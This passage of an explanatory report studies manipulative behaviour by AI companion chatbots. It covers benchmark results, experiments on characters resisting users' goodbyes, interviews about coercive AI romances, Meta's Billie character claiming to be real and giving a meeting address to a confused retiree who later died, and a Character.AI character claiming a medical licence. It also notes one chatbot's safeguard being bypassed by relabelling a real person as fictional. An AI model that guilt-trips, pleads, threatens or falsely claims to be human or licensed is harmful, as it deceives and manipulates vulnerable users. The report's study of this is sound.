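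*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to ten categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models. The average rate in English was about 29%, ranging from 11.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 43.6% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. This average isn't directly comparable with the earlier 48%, because the prompts and judges had changed. User retention was again very common, at 75.2% in English, while only 2.1% of answers in the relevant category presented the model as humanlike. Models that rarely pose as people can therefore still readily offer themselves as friends. That is a fault in a homework assistant, but companion apps openly sell friendship, so the user retention category would flag much of a companion's normal conversation.

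Those models are now old. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The benchmark covers much more than dark patterns. The models avoided the harmful behaviour being tested 53.1% of the time overall and 44.6% for psychological harms. They also encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with adults. The simulated users pushed for bad behaviour, so failures are probably rarer in ordinary use.

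### Where a manipulative reply comes from

Engagement training is only one possible source of a line like "Already? I was just about to tell you something." The company may have given its characters hidden instructions to discourage people from leaving. A company can also put such appeals in the app itself. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Character.AI's account-deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

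Alternatively, a user may have written a persona for a jealous girlfriend who hates being ignored. Better training makes a model follow such a persona more closely. At Meta, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions.

The line could also be an imitation of fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Chai's chatbot had extra training on novels, so it may have drafted such lines before any reward model existed. The origins can combine, with the novels supplying a clingy draft and the reward model choosing it. Separating them means changing one thing at a time:

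| Suspected origin | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement training | The same character with and without it | Pleading is more common with it |
| Company instructions | The same model with and without them | Pleading fades when they are gone |
| User-written persona | A clingy persona and a neutral one | Only the clingy persona pleads |
| Imitation of fiction | The model before and after training on novels, with no engagement training | Pleading increases after the novels |

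Meta ran a comparison of this kind on emojis, which its characters were overusing. It hid all emojis from the reward model so that the model could not reward them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, so the reward model was not the only cause. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages.

Outsiders can try a neutral persona, but they rarely have the hidden instructions or earlier versions of the model. They may also be testing a different product from the one people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the public chat interfaces and instead use the direct connection meant for software developers.

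This is why outputs alone can't prove what a company intended. Kran and colleagues say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but they examined only answers and could not systematically test the private instructions in commercial chatbots. Their results are evidence that some models favour those products, whether or not anyone designed them to. A model's written reasoning doesn't prove intent either. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models nearly always used that reasoning to defend harmful advice as good for the user, and it may not reflect what produced the reply.

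Better evidence of intent would come from inside the company, such as its instructions, its choice of reward, the test results staff saw and what they did about them. Chai's aim of keeping users is public, but its paper does not show that anyone there wanted characters to use guilt to keep them. A company might also discover in testing that its characters plead with users, see that retention has risen, and release the model anyway. It would then have chosen to keep pleading that it did not design. Under a law that does not require intent, a company could be liable whether it designed the pleading or only kept it.

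## Characters that resist a goodbye

When a user types "I'm heading off now", the character's next reply is the company's last chance to keep the chat going. The user has just said they want to leave, so a reply that works against that wish is easier to identify than flattery in the middle of a conversation. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues collected such replies from six apps and then tested them on people leaving a chat.

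Many users close the app without saying goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. The share was much higher after longer conversations, and on some apps it passed half. Users who have just spent a long time with a character are therefore the most likely to see a pleading reply. De Freitas points out that a farewell gives the app a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, and an app that earns money from engagement has an incentive to use it.

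### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The team audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character and then sending a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app, starting a new account or conversation each time so that the character could not draw on earlier chats. Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

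| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect (the character implies that leaving hurts it) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 15.5% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
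| Ignoring the goodbye | The character asks what the user had for dinner (an invented example). | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

PolyBuzz's characters used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of their replies to farewells, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5%, Chai's in 13.5% and Flourish's in none. Excluding Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, or 37.4%. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31.2%. An early abstract of the study gave 43%, which matches neither figure. The abstract may have excluded Chai as well as Flourish, since the other four apps average 43.4%, but the published counts support 37.4%.

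Chai's low rate is surprising, because the company trained its characters to get users to send another message. Perhaps pleading doesn't get many replies from Chai's regular users. The version tested may also have differed from the one those users see, since the team reached Chai's characters through an interface for software developers.

The order of the other apps is also somewhat uncertain. With 200 replies from each, the gap between Replika and Character.AI could easily be chance. The gap between PolyBuzz and Character.AI is far too large to be chance, but it may be due more to the characters than to the companies' models. On both apps, and on Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen. If possessive boyfriend characters are popular on one app and wizards on another, the first app will produce more possessive replies even if both run on the same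 model.

The tactics also differ in severity. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and nobody would call it abuse. On the five apps, characters answered about 50 of the 1,000 farewells with some form of restraint and about 79 by claiming to be hurt. Those replies are harder to excuse because they came after only four exchanges, when the character and the user had no shared history.

### Trying the replies on people

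To test whether the tactics work, the team built its own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2025, it paid 1,161 people $3 each to chat with Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then told them that their required time was over and asked them to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could end the conversation with a prominent button, which asked them to confirm, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that the team would pay them a little extra for staying.

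The averages after Jessie's reply were as follows:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five lines beat the plain goodbye on every measure. The Harvard Gazette says all six tactics have this effect, but the experiment did not test one of them, ignoring the user's goodbye.

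The study's best-known result is that manipulative farewells raised engagement by "up to 14 times". This appears to come from the message counts. People sent 0.23 messages on average after the plain goodbye and 3.60 after the fear-of-missing-out line, so the gain is 3.37 messages:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

Dividing one average by the other gives an even larger figure, 15.7. Both figures are large mainly because the starting point is close to zero. After a plain goodbye, at least 77% of people sent nothing more. The time people stayed rose only about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. The extra time, about 82 seconds, adds about 9% to a 15-minute chat.

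A gain of 9% would still matter to a company with millions of users if it lasted. Jessie's line was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It may work well on a first evening and badly on the thirtieth, once the user has learned that what follows is never very interesting. The experiment did not test this, because no participant heard the line from Jessie in a second session.

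The fear-of-missing-out line mentions something without revealing it, so anyone who wants to hear it has to send at least one message. The plain goodbye ("Goodbye and take care") gives the user nothing to answer. No group received a friendly reply that left the conversation open, such as "Have a good evening! Are you doing anything nice?" The experiment therefore shows that the manipulative lines hold people longer than a clean ending does, but not how much of the difference is due to manipulation and how much to simply leaving the conversation open. Message length offers some support for the second explanation. People wrote about five words per message after the fear-of-missing-out line, often little more than "Sure what is it?", compared with about ten after the restraint line.

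In June, the team ran a second experiment to test whether people were easier to keep in a conversation after a longer acquaintance. 1,160 people chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes, and Jessie answered their goodbyes with either the plain farewell or the fear-of-missing-out line. People again stayed much longer after the fear-of-missing-out line, and the length of the earlier chat made no measurable difference. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that nobody should therefore feel immune. The result suggests that the tactic works without attachment, but 15 minutes with an unfamiliar character is a poor test of how people respond after months with a companion.

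### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The charge of manipulation would be much weaker if people stayed because they were having fun. The team therefore asked participants in the first experiment how curious, angry or guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how much they had felt they would enjoy chatting more. To test whether any of these feelings could explain the longer stays, the team checked whether the reply increased the feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more.

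Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the gains. In the second experiment, curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the fear-of-missing-out line and 51 after the plain goodbye, while expected enjoyment was about 57 in both groups.

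This is good evidence that the line did not work by making people expect a better time. But measured curiosity accounts for only a small part of the effect. In the second experiment, it explained about 6 or 7 extra seconds and 0.3 of an extra message, while the whole gain in the first experiment was 82 seconds and more than three messages. The questionnaire may have missed some of the curiosity, and some people may have replied only because it is customary to answer when somebody has one more thing to say. The enjoyment questions covered whether carrying on had seemed likely to be fun, so they don't show whether people liked the extra minute.

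To see what people did with that time, the researchers read about 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative line. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. The "engagement" in these results therefore includes many repeated goodbyes, which a company's dashboard would count as activity even though the user was trying to leave.

Going by that figure, most of the participants who replied did want to leave. This answers the objection that they were paid strangers who said goodbye because the instructions told them to, and so might have had no real wish to go. But the figure also limits the conclusion, because the tactics delayed people without changing their minds. Whether a delay of a minute or so makes someone worse off depends on what they were leaving to do, which the experiment did not measure.

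The researchers classed 42.8% of the replies as polite, 30.5% as curious and 14.8% as negative, and a reply could fall into more than one class. The restraint line provoked the most hostility, in 32.6% of replies, including "Are you threatening me?" Still, 43.5% of replies to that line were polite, and one person offered to come back after eight in the evening. When Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, one participant answered that Jessie would now stop existing, "lol", and another reassured her that she had "been more than enough".

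These people knew they were talking to an AI. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, interviewed Michal Luria, who studies dark patterns in chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Luria argues that very few users mistake a chatbot for a human, and that knowing it is an AI doesn't change how they respond. The polite replies to Jessie support the second point, since people treated her departure scene as a social occasion with rules even though they knew what she was.

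The team detected no effect from guilt, although the line "I exist solely for you" seems written to produce it. They had expected this, because guilt usually depends on an existing relationship and Jessie had none with anyone. Emotional neglect was the weakest tactic in the experiment, but it could be much stronger between a user and a companion they have talked to for two years.

### Whether users blame the company

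A company might drop these tactics on its own if they drove customers away. In a final experiment, the team asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app from an invented company, Companiona. Each read a goodbye and one reply, then rated on 100-point scales whether they would stop using the app, criticise it to others and hold the company liable, and whether the company deserved to be sued.

The restraint line provoked the strongest negative reaction. After it, the average intention to stop using the app was 73.8, compared with 45.6 after a neutral reply, and the intention to criticise the company rose from 35.5 to 67.3. Emotional neglect provoked a nearly as strong reaction, and both lines also raised the ratings for liability and for deserving a lawsuit. Pressure to answer made people more willing to leave and complain, but it had no clear effect on the two legal ratings. The leaving-too-soon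 line raised only the liability rating, from 58.0 to 65.8.

The fear-of-missing-out line raised none of the four measures. Intention to stop using the app was slightly lower than after the neutral reply, at 42.9, though the difference could be chance. So people stayed longest after this tactic and showed no sign of punishing the company for it. A firm that tested all five tactics and kept whichever raised engagement without complaints would keep this one.

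De Freitas explained the result to Karpas by saying that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But readers in the team's study rated all five lines, including the fear-of-missing-out line, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They apparently noticed something but did not mind it enough to want to leave or complain. They were reading a short exchange at leisure, though, and manipulation may be harder to spot in one's own conversation.

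Noticing the manipulation may matter even when users don't complain. According to a newer summary of the research, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), people who perceive a manipulative intention are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. If so, teaching users to recognise manipulative replies could make those replies less effective. The summary doesn't give the size of this effect. It also omits the "14 times" figure and says only that manipulation occurred in "over one-third" of farewell replies, which is safer and closer to the counts.

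None of this shows what real customers would do, because someone who says they would leave an imaginary app has no history there to lose. A Replika user with two years of saved conversations might dislike a clingy goodbye much more and still renew the subscription. The ratings are better evidence about first impressions, which matter most to an app trying to turn new users into paying ones.

After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's goodbye on Reddit, and others called her clingy, whiny or possessive. One wrote that she reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left.

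### Romances that were hard to end

Chen and Hiniker found a companion that had made the same threat. Their September 2026 study covers romances that had lasted between one month and two years, including the long relationships that the Harvard experiments could not cover. The 16 participants were each interviewed for about an hour. Thirteen then shared excerpts from their chat histories in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Ten participants were still with their companions. Six had their romances with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

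A 21-year-old woman began a relationship with a character on Character.AI that another user had modelled on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. She had not read the book, and at first the character seemed a gentleman. Later he called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to break up with him, he wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew he was not a real person, but the message still frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

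In this case, the user lost more than a minute, despite having done exactly what a friend would have advised. The persona is a likely source of the threat, but that doesn't explain why the service let the character send it. A company can screen a character's messages for threats of suicide without knowing who wrote the persona or why.

A 23-year-old user of an app called BIMOBIMO described the clearest connection with money. During arguments, her AI boyfriend would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited the number of free messages per day, and she said quarrels used them up quickly, "and then you have to pay for more". The relationship created the demand for messages, at times when stopping would have left a quarrel unresolved overnight.

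Her account can't show that the app starts quarrels to sell messages, but the company's records could settle this. If quarrels happened more often as users approached the limit, or less often among subscribers with no limit, that explanation would look much stronger.

Other companions let the user go but still drew attention back to themselves. A young man's ChatGPT companion wished him a good day at school and said it wanted to hear about it that night. Another time, when he complained that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman visiting her human boyfriend received notifications from her Character.AI companion asking why she was "with a person and not me". An audit of replies to farewells would miss the last two examples because neither followed a goodbye.

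One woman's Replika companion said goodbye in a way that made her doubt her decision to delete the app. When she logged in again years later for the study, the character said it had missed her. Yet it had once agreed that she should go out and talk to people, adding that until then she would always have it. It is hard to say whether that reply was encouragement or a way to keep her using the app, and it may well have been both.

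Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. These patterns are older than chatbots and include pop-ups worded to sound disappointed when someone declines an offer, and on-screen characters that press a user to do something. Generative AI makes the pressure more personal, because the character can refer to a user's own boyfriend, exams or evening plans.

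The definition fits the plea "I need you" better than it fits the most effective line in the Harvard experiments, which appealed to fear of missing out. That line worked after five minutes, through curiosity and perhaps ordinary manners, so it hardly required a relationship. The word "deceptive" is also too strong for some of the examples. In the quarrels over free messages, the boyfriend's anger may be the only false part, and the user may have understood that the boyfriend was software.

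Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", though chats and interviews can't show what the companies intended. The range of products makes a single commercial explanation less likely. Claude and DeepSeek were not sold as romantic partners, and a user who asks a general assistant to play a devoted lover has helped design the character.

The study can show that these behaviours occur in several products and that some users find them frightening or expensive, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, one case among 16 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and wrote to people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships. They also asked directly about conflicts, and participants chose which excerpts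 to share. Dramatic stories were likely to come up, while people who were ashamed of a relationship may have stayed away.

The interviews are most useful on guilt, where the experiments found nothing. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. She came to believe that he felt alive only while they were talking and might need company more than she did. Jessie could not have produced that belief in 15 minutes. Such a belief gives a user a reason to stay other than curiosity, and that reason grows with the relationship. Testing its strength would require giving some long-term users a companion that accepts goodbyes gracefully, then comparing their outcomes with those of users whose companions plead.

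## "Big sis Billie": a Meta character that said she was real

The users Chen and Hiniker interviewed knew that their companions were software, even when they worried about the companions' feelings. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, seems to have believed that a chatbot he had met on Facebook was a young woman waiting for him in New York. In March 2025, aged 76, he fell on his way to meet her and died three days later. The main account is *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation that drew on interviews with his family and chat transcripts they shared.

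### A sister written by Meta

Meta introduced Billie in autumn 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, many of them linked to celebrities. Billie had the face of Kendall Jenner, a model and reality television star, and Meta promoted the character as a "ride-or-die older sister" who gave advice. Less than a year later, Meta deleted these characters and called them a learning experience. It kept a variant, Big sis Billie, in Messenger. The variant had a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman but the same opening line, which introduced Billie as "your older sister and confidante".

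Users write most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta created Billie and ran the model behind her, so no outside creator can be blamed for the persona. Meta advertised her as an older sister, a role that doesn't call for romance. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, said flirting was "fully baked in" to Meta's companions and that it was hard to keep conversations away from it unless the user objected. His article doesn't quote Billie's hidden instructions, so we can't tell from it whether anyone at Meta asked for a flirtatious sister or whether the flirting came from training.

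### How the chat turned romantic

Nobody knows how Wongbandue found Billie. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. His daughter Julie said that every reply from then on was flirtatious and ended in heart emojis. The transcript is only about a thousand words long.

At first he addressed the character as his sister and said she should visit him in the United States, where he would show her a wonderful time. Billie asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. In often garbled messages, he said that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked her. When he wrote that he would not die before meeting her, the character said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested that they wait and meet first. Billie offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He proposed visiting her instead, and the character replied that it lived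 a twenty-minute drive away and could leave the door unlocked.

He then asked repeatedly whether she was real. The character answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York, with the door code BILLIE4U, and asked whether it should expect a kiss.

Wongbandue was the first to mention a visit, and when Billie offered to come to him, he suggested going to her instead, so headlines about a chatbot luring a man to New York simplify this exchange. But he never asked for romantic role-play or suggested physical contact. The romance came from the character, which also assured him that she was real and gave him an address. He seems to have asked whether she was real because he wanted to know, and there is no sign that he was playing along with a story, as a user does when a fictional detective claims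 to be human.

### The evening of 25 March

Wongbandue had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

When he began packing on 25 March, he would not say whom he was going to see. Linda feared someone was luring him to the city to rob him. The family spent the day trying to keep him at home, and at one point Linda hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. At 8:45 that evening he set off for the train station at a jog, pulling a suitcase. About half an hour later, the tag stopped beside a car park at Rutgers University, roughly two miles away. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and was not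 breathing when an ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse but found he was brain dead. He died on 28 March, after his family decided to end life support.

### The labels on the screen

The chat opened with a notice: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the character's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture. A user could easily think the mark meant that Meta had confirmed a woman's identity, when it could only mean that this was Meta's genuine Billie character.

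Wongbandue may never have read the notice. Even someone who did might take it as a warning about unreliable messages, since it does not say that Billie doesn't exist. His questions suggest that he had doubts, and the character's answer contradicted the notice just when the truth might have stopped him. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex Center doubted that a one-line disclaimer would be enough, partly because it is hard to make sure that the companion won't contradict it.

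The setting also made the labels less effective. Billie's messages were at the top of Wongbandue's inbox, just above his chats with family and with friends in Thailand. When the family opened Messenger the day after his fall, Linda asked who the woman was. Julie told her it was an AI, and Linda replied, "It's a what?" Linda had no reported impairment, and she too began by taking Billie for a person, though one family's experience can't show how often such labels fail.

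### What Meta's rules left out

Staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots used an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, to judge which replies were acceptable. A second Reuters article, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rulebook.

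Meta's rulebook placed no restriction on characters telling users that they were real or proposing to meet in person, though it did not expressly permit them to claim to be human. It was also lenient about false statements in general. One example allowed a chatbot to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The same reasoning would allow a character to say "I'm REAL". Yet the rulebook required a disclaimer on an invented story about a living British royal's health. Meta had therefore considered how false statements could harm their subjects, but had paid less attention to the people who might believe them.

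Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that, given these rules, one could say such an outcome was "essentially, predicted". A trainer who saw Billie claim to be real had no rule in that document for marking the reply as unacceptable. But the missing rule does not show that anyone at Meta foresaw a confused man setting out for New York, so Garofalo's claim goes too far.

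Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its characters could say they were real. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", which does not answer the family's complaint. A spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed the rulebook was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed passages that had allowed romantic conversations with children, and Stone called those passages erroneous. Meta kept the provisions that allowed characters to give false information and to engage in romantic role-play with adults.

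### Later tests and changes

Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters. The characters proposed themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly refused, often suggested meeting without being asked, and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie suggested a date at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan, which is a more convincing destination than 123 Main Street. The behaviour therefore did not depend on Wongbandue's confused messages.

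The changes that followed mainly protected teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) describes "interim changes" that limited minors to characters for education and creativity and restricted their access to others, such as "Step Mom". Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Business Insider later obtained revised guidelines for Meta's contractors, which aimed to prevent inappropriate conversations with children. Senators Josh Hawley and Edward J. Markey wrote to the company. Hawley wanted an investigation that would cover deception as well as danger to children. Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (2025), requested a copy of the rulebook and asked Meta to stop minors using its chatbots.

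The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reports that Billie's Instagram account went offline, but it is unclear whether the character is still available in Messenger. Meta does not appear to have announced a rule against characters claiming to be human in chats with adults.

Meta still allowed sexual role-play with adults in November 2026. Cole (2026), in *No One Is Like This*, reports a test by Vanniall, an adult performer who posed as one of her own fans and asked Meta's assistant, Muse, to play her at a convention. Muse refused to portray her as someone who never says no or to act out her consent. It then agreed to play a supposedly fictional woman who was indistinguishable from her, and escalated the fan's sexual advances. The test shows that Muse's safeguards could fail once the user relabelled a real person as fictional. It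 doesn't show whether Muse would deceive someone who sincerely asked if it was human, because Vanniall had requested the role-play and knew she was talking to software.

Wongbandue's family does not appear to have sued. Other families have sued Meta over social media's harm to children. In August, Huamani (2026) reported in *I think that we're going to make history here* that the company had already lost two such suits that year. Those cases did not concern an adult deceived by a character.

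### What caused the death

The chat transcript is strong evidence of what the character wrote, but the link between its words and the fall depends on other evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Billie said it was real and gave an address | The transcript | Established |
| Wongbandue set out to meet Billie | The invitation, his suitcase, and no sign on his phone of another friend in New York | Very likely |
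| He would have stayed at home if Billie had said it was a chatbot | Julie's opinion that this "would probably have deterred him" | Plausible, but impossible to test |
| The trip led to the fall | The tracking tag and the family's account of his departure | Very likely, though exactly why he fell is unknown |

The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck". He was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, which could make anyone fall, and Horwitz told Hendrix that the death "unquestionably" involved "a lot of bad luck". AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* describes the chat as "linked to" the fall. But OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot*, an AI-generated entry, calls the death "a direct consequence" of the chatbot's output, which leaves out his illness, the hurried journey and the fall. One summary in the same entry says Meta denied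 direct causation, although the company had declined to comment to Reuters.

Nobody could have predicted a fall beside that car park, but Meta is still responsible for the false claim, because it is easy to predict that someone who believes an invitation may act on it. Mahari expects such cases to be hard to win because the harm comes from what users do after the chat. He would rather require companies to design their characters responsibly than rely on lawsuits after someone is hurt.

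### The reasonable user and the impaired one

The FTC's reasonable-consumer test accounts for a group's vulnerability only if a company targets that group, and Meta offered Billie to Messenger users in general, not to people with dementia specifically. Meta could therefore argue that a reasonable adult would notice the letters "AI", recognise 123 Main Street as a made-up address and treat the exchange as a joke. Mahari himself thinks that most people who use AI companions do not believe the companions are human.

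But a reasonable person who sincerely asks whether someone is real does not expect the product to answer falsely. The disclaimer is also a weak defence, because the character directly contradicted it. One could therefore argue deception even without considering Wongbandue's illness.

His illness also makes the test harder to apply, because it was developed for advertisements that showed many people the same message. Billie's replies were written for one man, who had just mentioned his stroke and his confusion. A salesperson who heard this and then lied to him would have a poor defence in saying that most customers would have seen through the lie. It is much less clear whether the law should treat what a user tells a character as something the company knows, since its employees may never have read the chat.

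The number of users also matters. Horwitz spoke of a product that Meta had rolled out to three billion people. If one in 100,000 believed such a claim and acted on it, that would be 30,000 people. A company cannot identify all of them in advance. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Hendrix that ageing or a personal crisis can make a previously unaffected person vulnerable. Age checks would not have protected Wongbandue. A character that said it was an AI when he asked whether it was real might have helped him, and would have taken little away from users who enjoy fiction. However, it is hard to tell a sincere question from one asked within a story.

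### What Meta stood to gain

Billie did not ask Wongbandue to buy anything in the reported chat, so this was not commercial steering. Any gain to Meta would have come through engagement. Current and former employees told Horwitz that Meta's chatbot policies reflected its emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

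Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project argues that users' emotional investment "directly translates into revenue" for chatbot companies, but Horwitz told Hendrix it was still unclear to him how digital companions would make a lot of money. A chat of a thousand words can't have earned Meta much. Flirting may keep a user typing, but an invitation to New York is a poor way to hold his attention, because a user who believes it will stop chatting and go. The pursuit of engagement may therefore explain Billie's flirting better than the address, which the model may have produced simply because the flirtation had reached the point where two people would arrange to meet.

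## Character.AI: characters that claim to be human or licensed

Meta wrote Billie itself, whereas users have written millions of characters on Character.AI. Some of these characters call themselves doctors or therapists. The company displays a notice in every chat to remind users that the character is not a real person and that they should not rely on it for professional advice. In the same chat, the character may still claim to be human or to have a medical licence.

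Everyone sees the same notice, but the model writes the character's claim during the chat, often in answer to a direct question, and can tailor it to the user's symptoms or home state. Some users may believe both the notice and the claim. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against Character.AI, cites a company help page for users whose character "started speaking as if it were a real person behind the keyboard" and who want to know whether anyone is watching the chat. These users may accept that the character is normally software but still suspect that a person has taken over.

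### Emilie's medical licence

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a character named Emilie. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose Emilie, whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times, though the state does not say how many users there were.

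The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether the character could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it answered. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with the British medical regulator. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said that it was licensed there too and had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and it gave its licence number as PS306189, which is not a valid number for a Pennsylvania medical licence.

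Pennsylvania brought the case under its Medical Practice Act, which is decades old and does not mention chatbots. The act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to do so, for example by using the title of physician. The state does not have to show that anyone was injured. This helps its case, because the only patient in the complaint was an investigator who knew he was testing a chatbot. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen note that the state does not argue that Emilie's medical remarks were wrong.

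In its complaint, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania asks only for an order to stop the unlawful practice of medicine, not for a fine or compensation. The governor's announcement, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, adds that the state wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *No AI Law, No Problem*, a note from the law firm Duane Morris, stressed in May that no court had ruled on the allegations, and the later Petrie-Flom Center essay treats the outcome as open.

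To win, Pennsylvania must persuade the court that when Emilie claims a licence, the company is holding itself out as a doctor. The company can reply that a user created the character. But that user is unlikely to have prepared a licence number for whichever state a patient might mention. The model probably invented the number because a real psychiatrist would have one, although the complaint does not reproduce Emilie's hidden instructions, which could confirm this. If it did, the most important false statement came from the company's model and not from the user who gave Emilie her role.

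Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen doubt that a victory would have a wide effect. Companies can stop their characters from claiming licences, and they now have good reason to. The harder cases involve a chatbot that claims no qualification but asks about symptoms, interprets them and suggests exercises. In mental health care, talking is often the treatment, so it is not obvious when a supportive chat becomes the practice of medicine. California's AB 489 addresses titles more directly by prohibiting AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence. Tennessee has a narrower ban on mental health titles, and Oregon has one on nursing titles.

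### Earlier chatbot therapists

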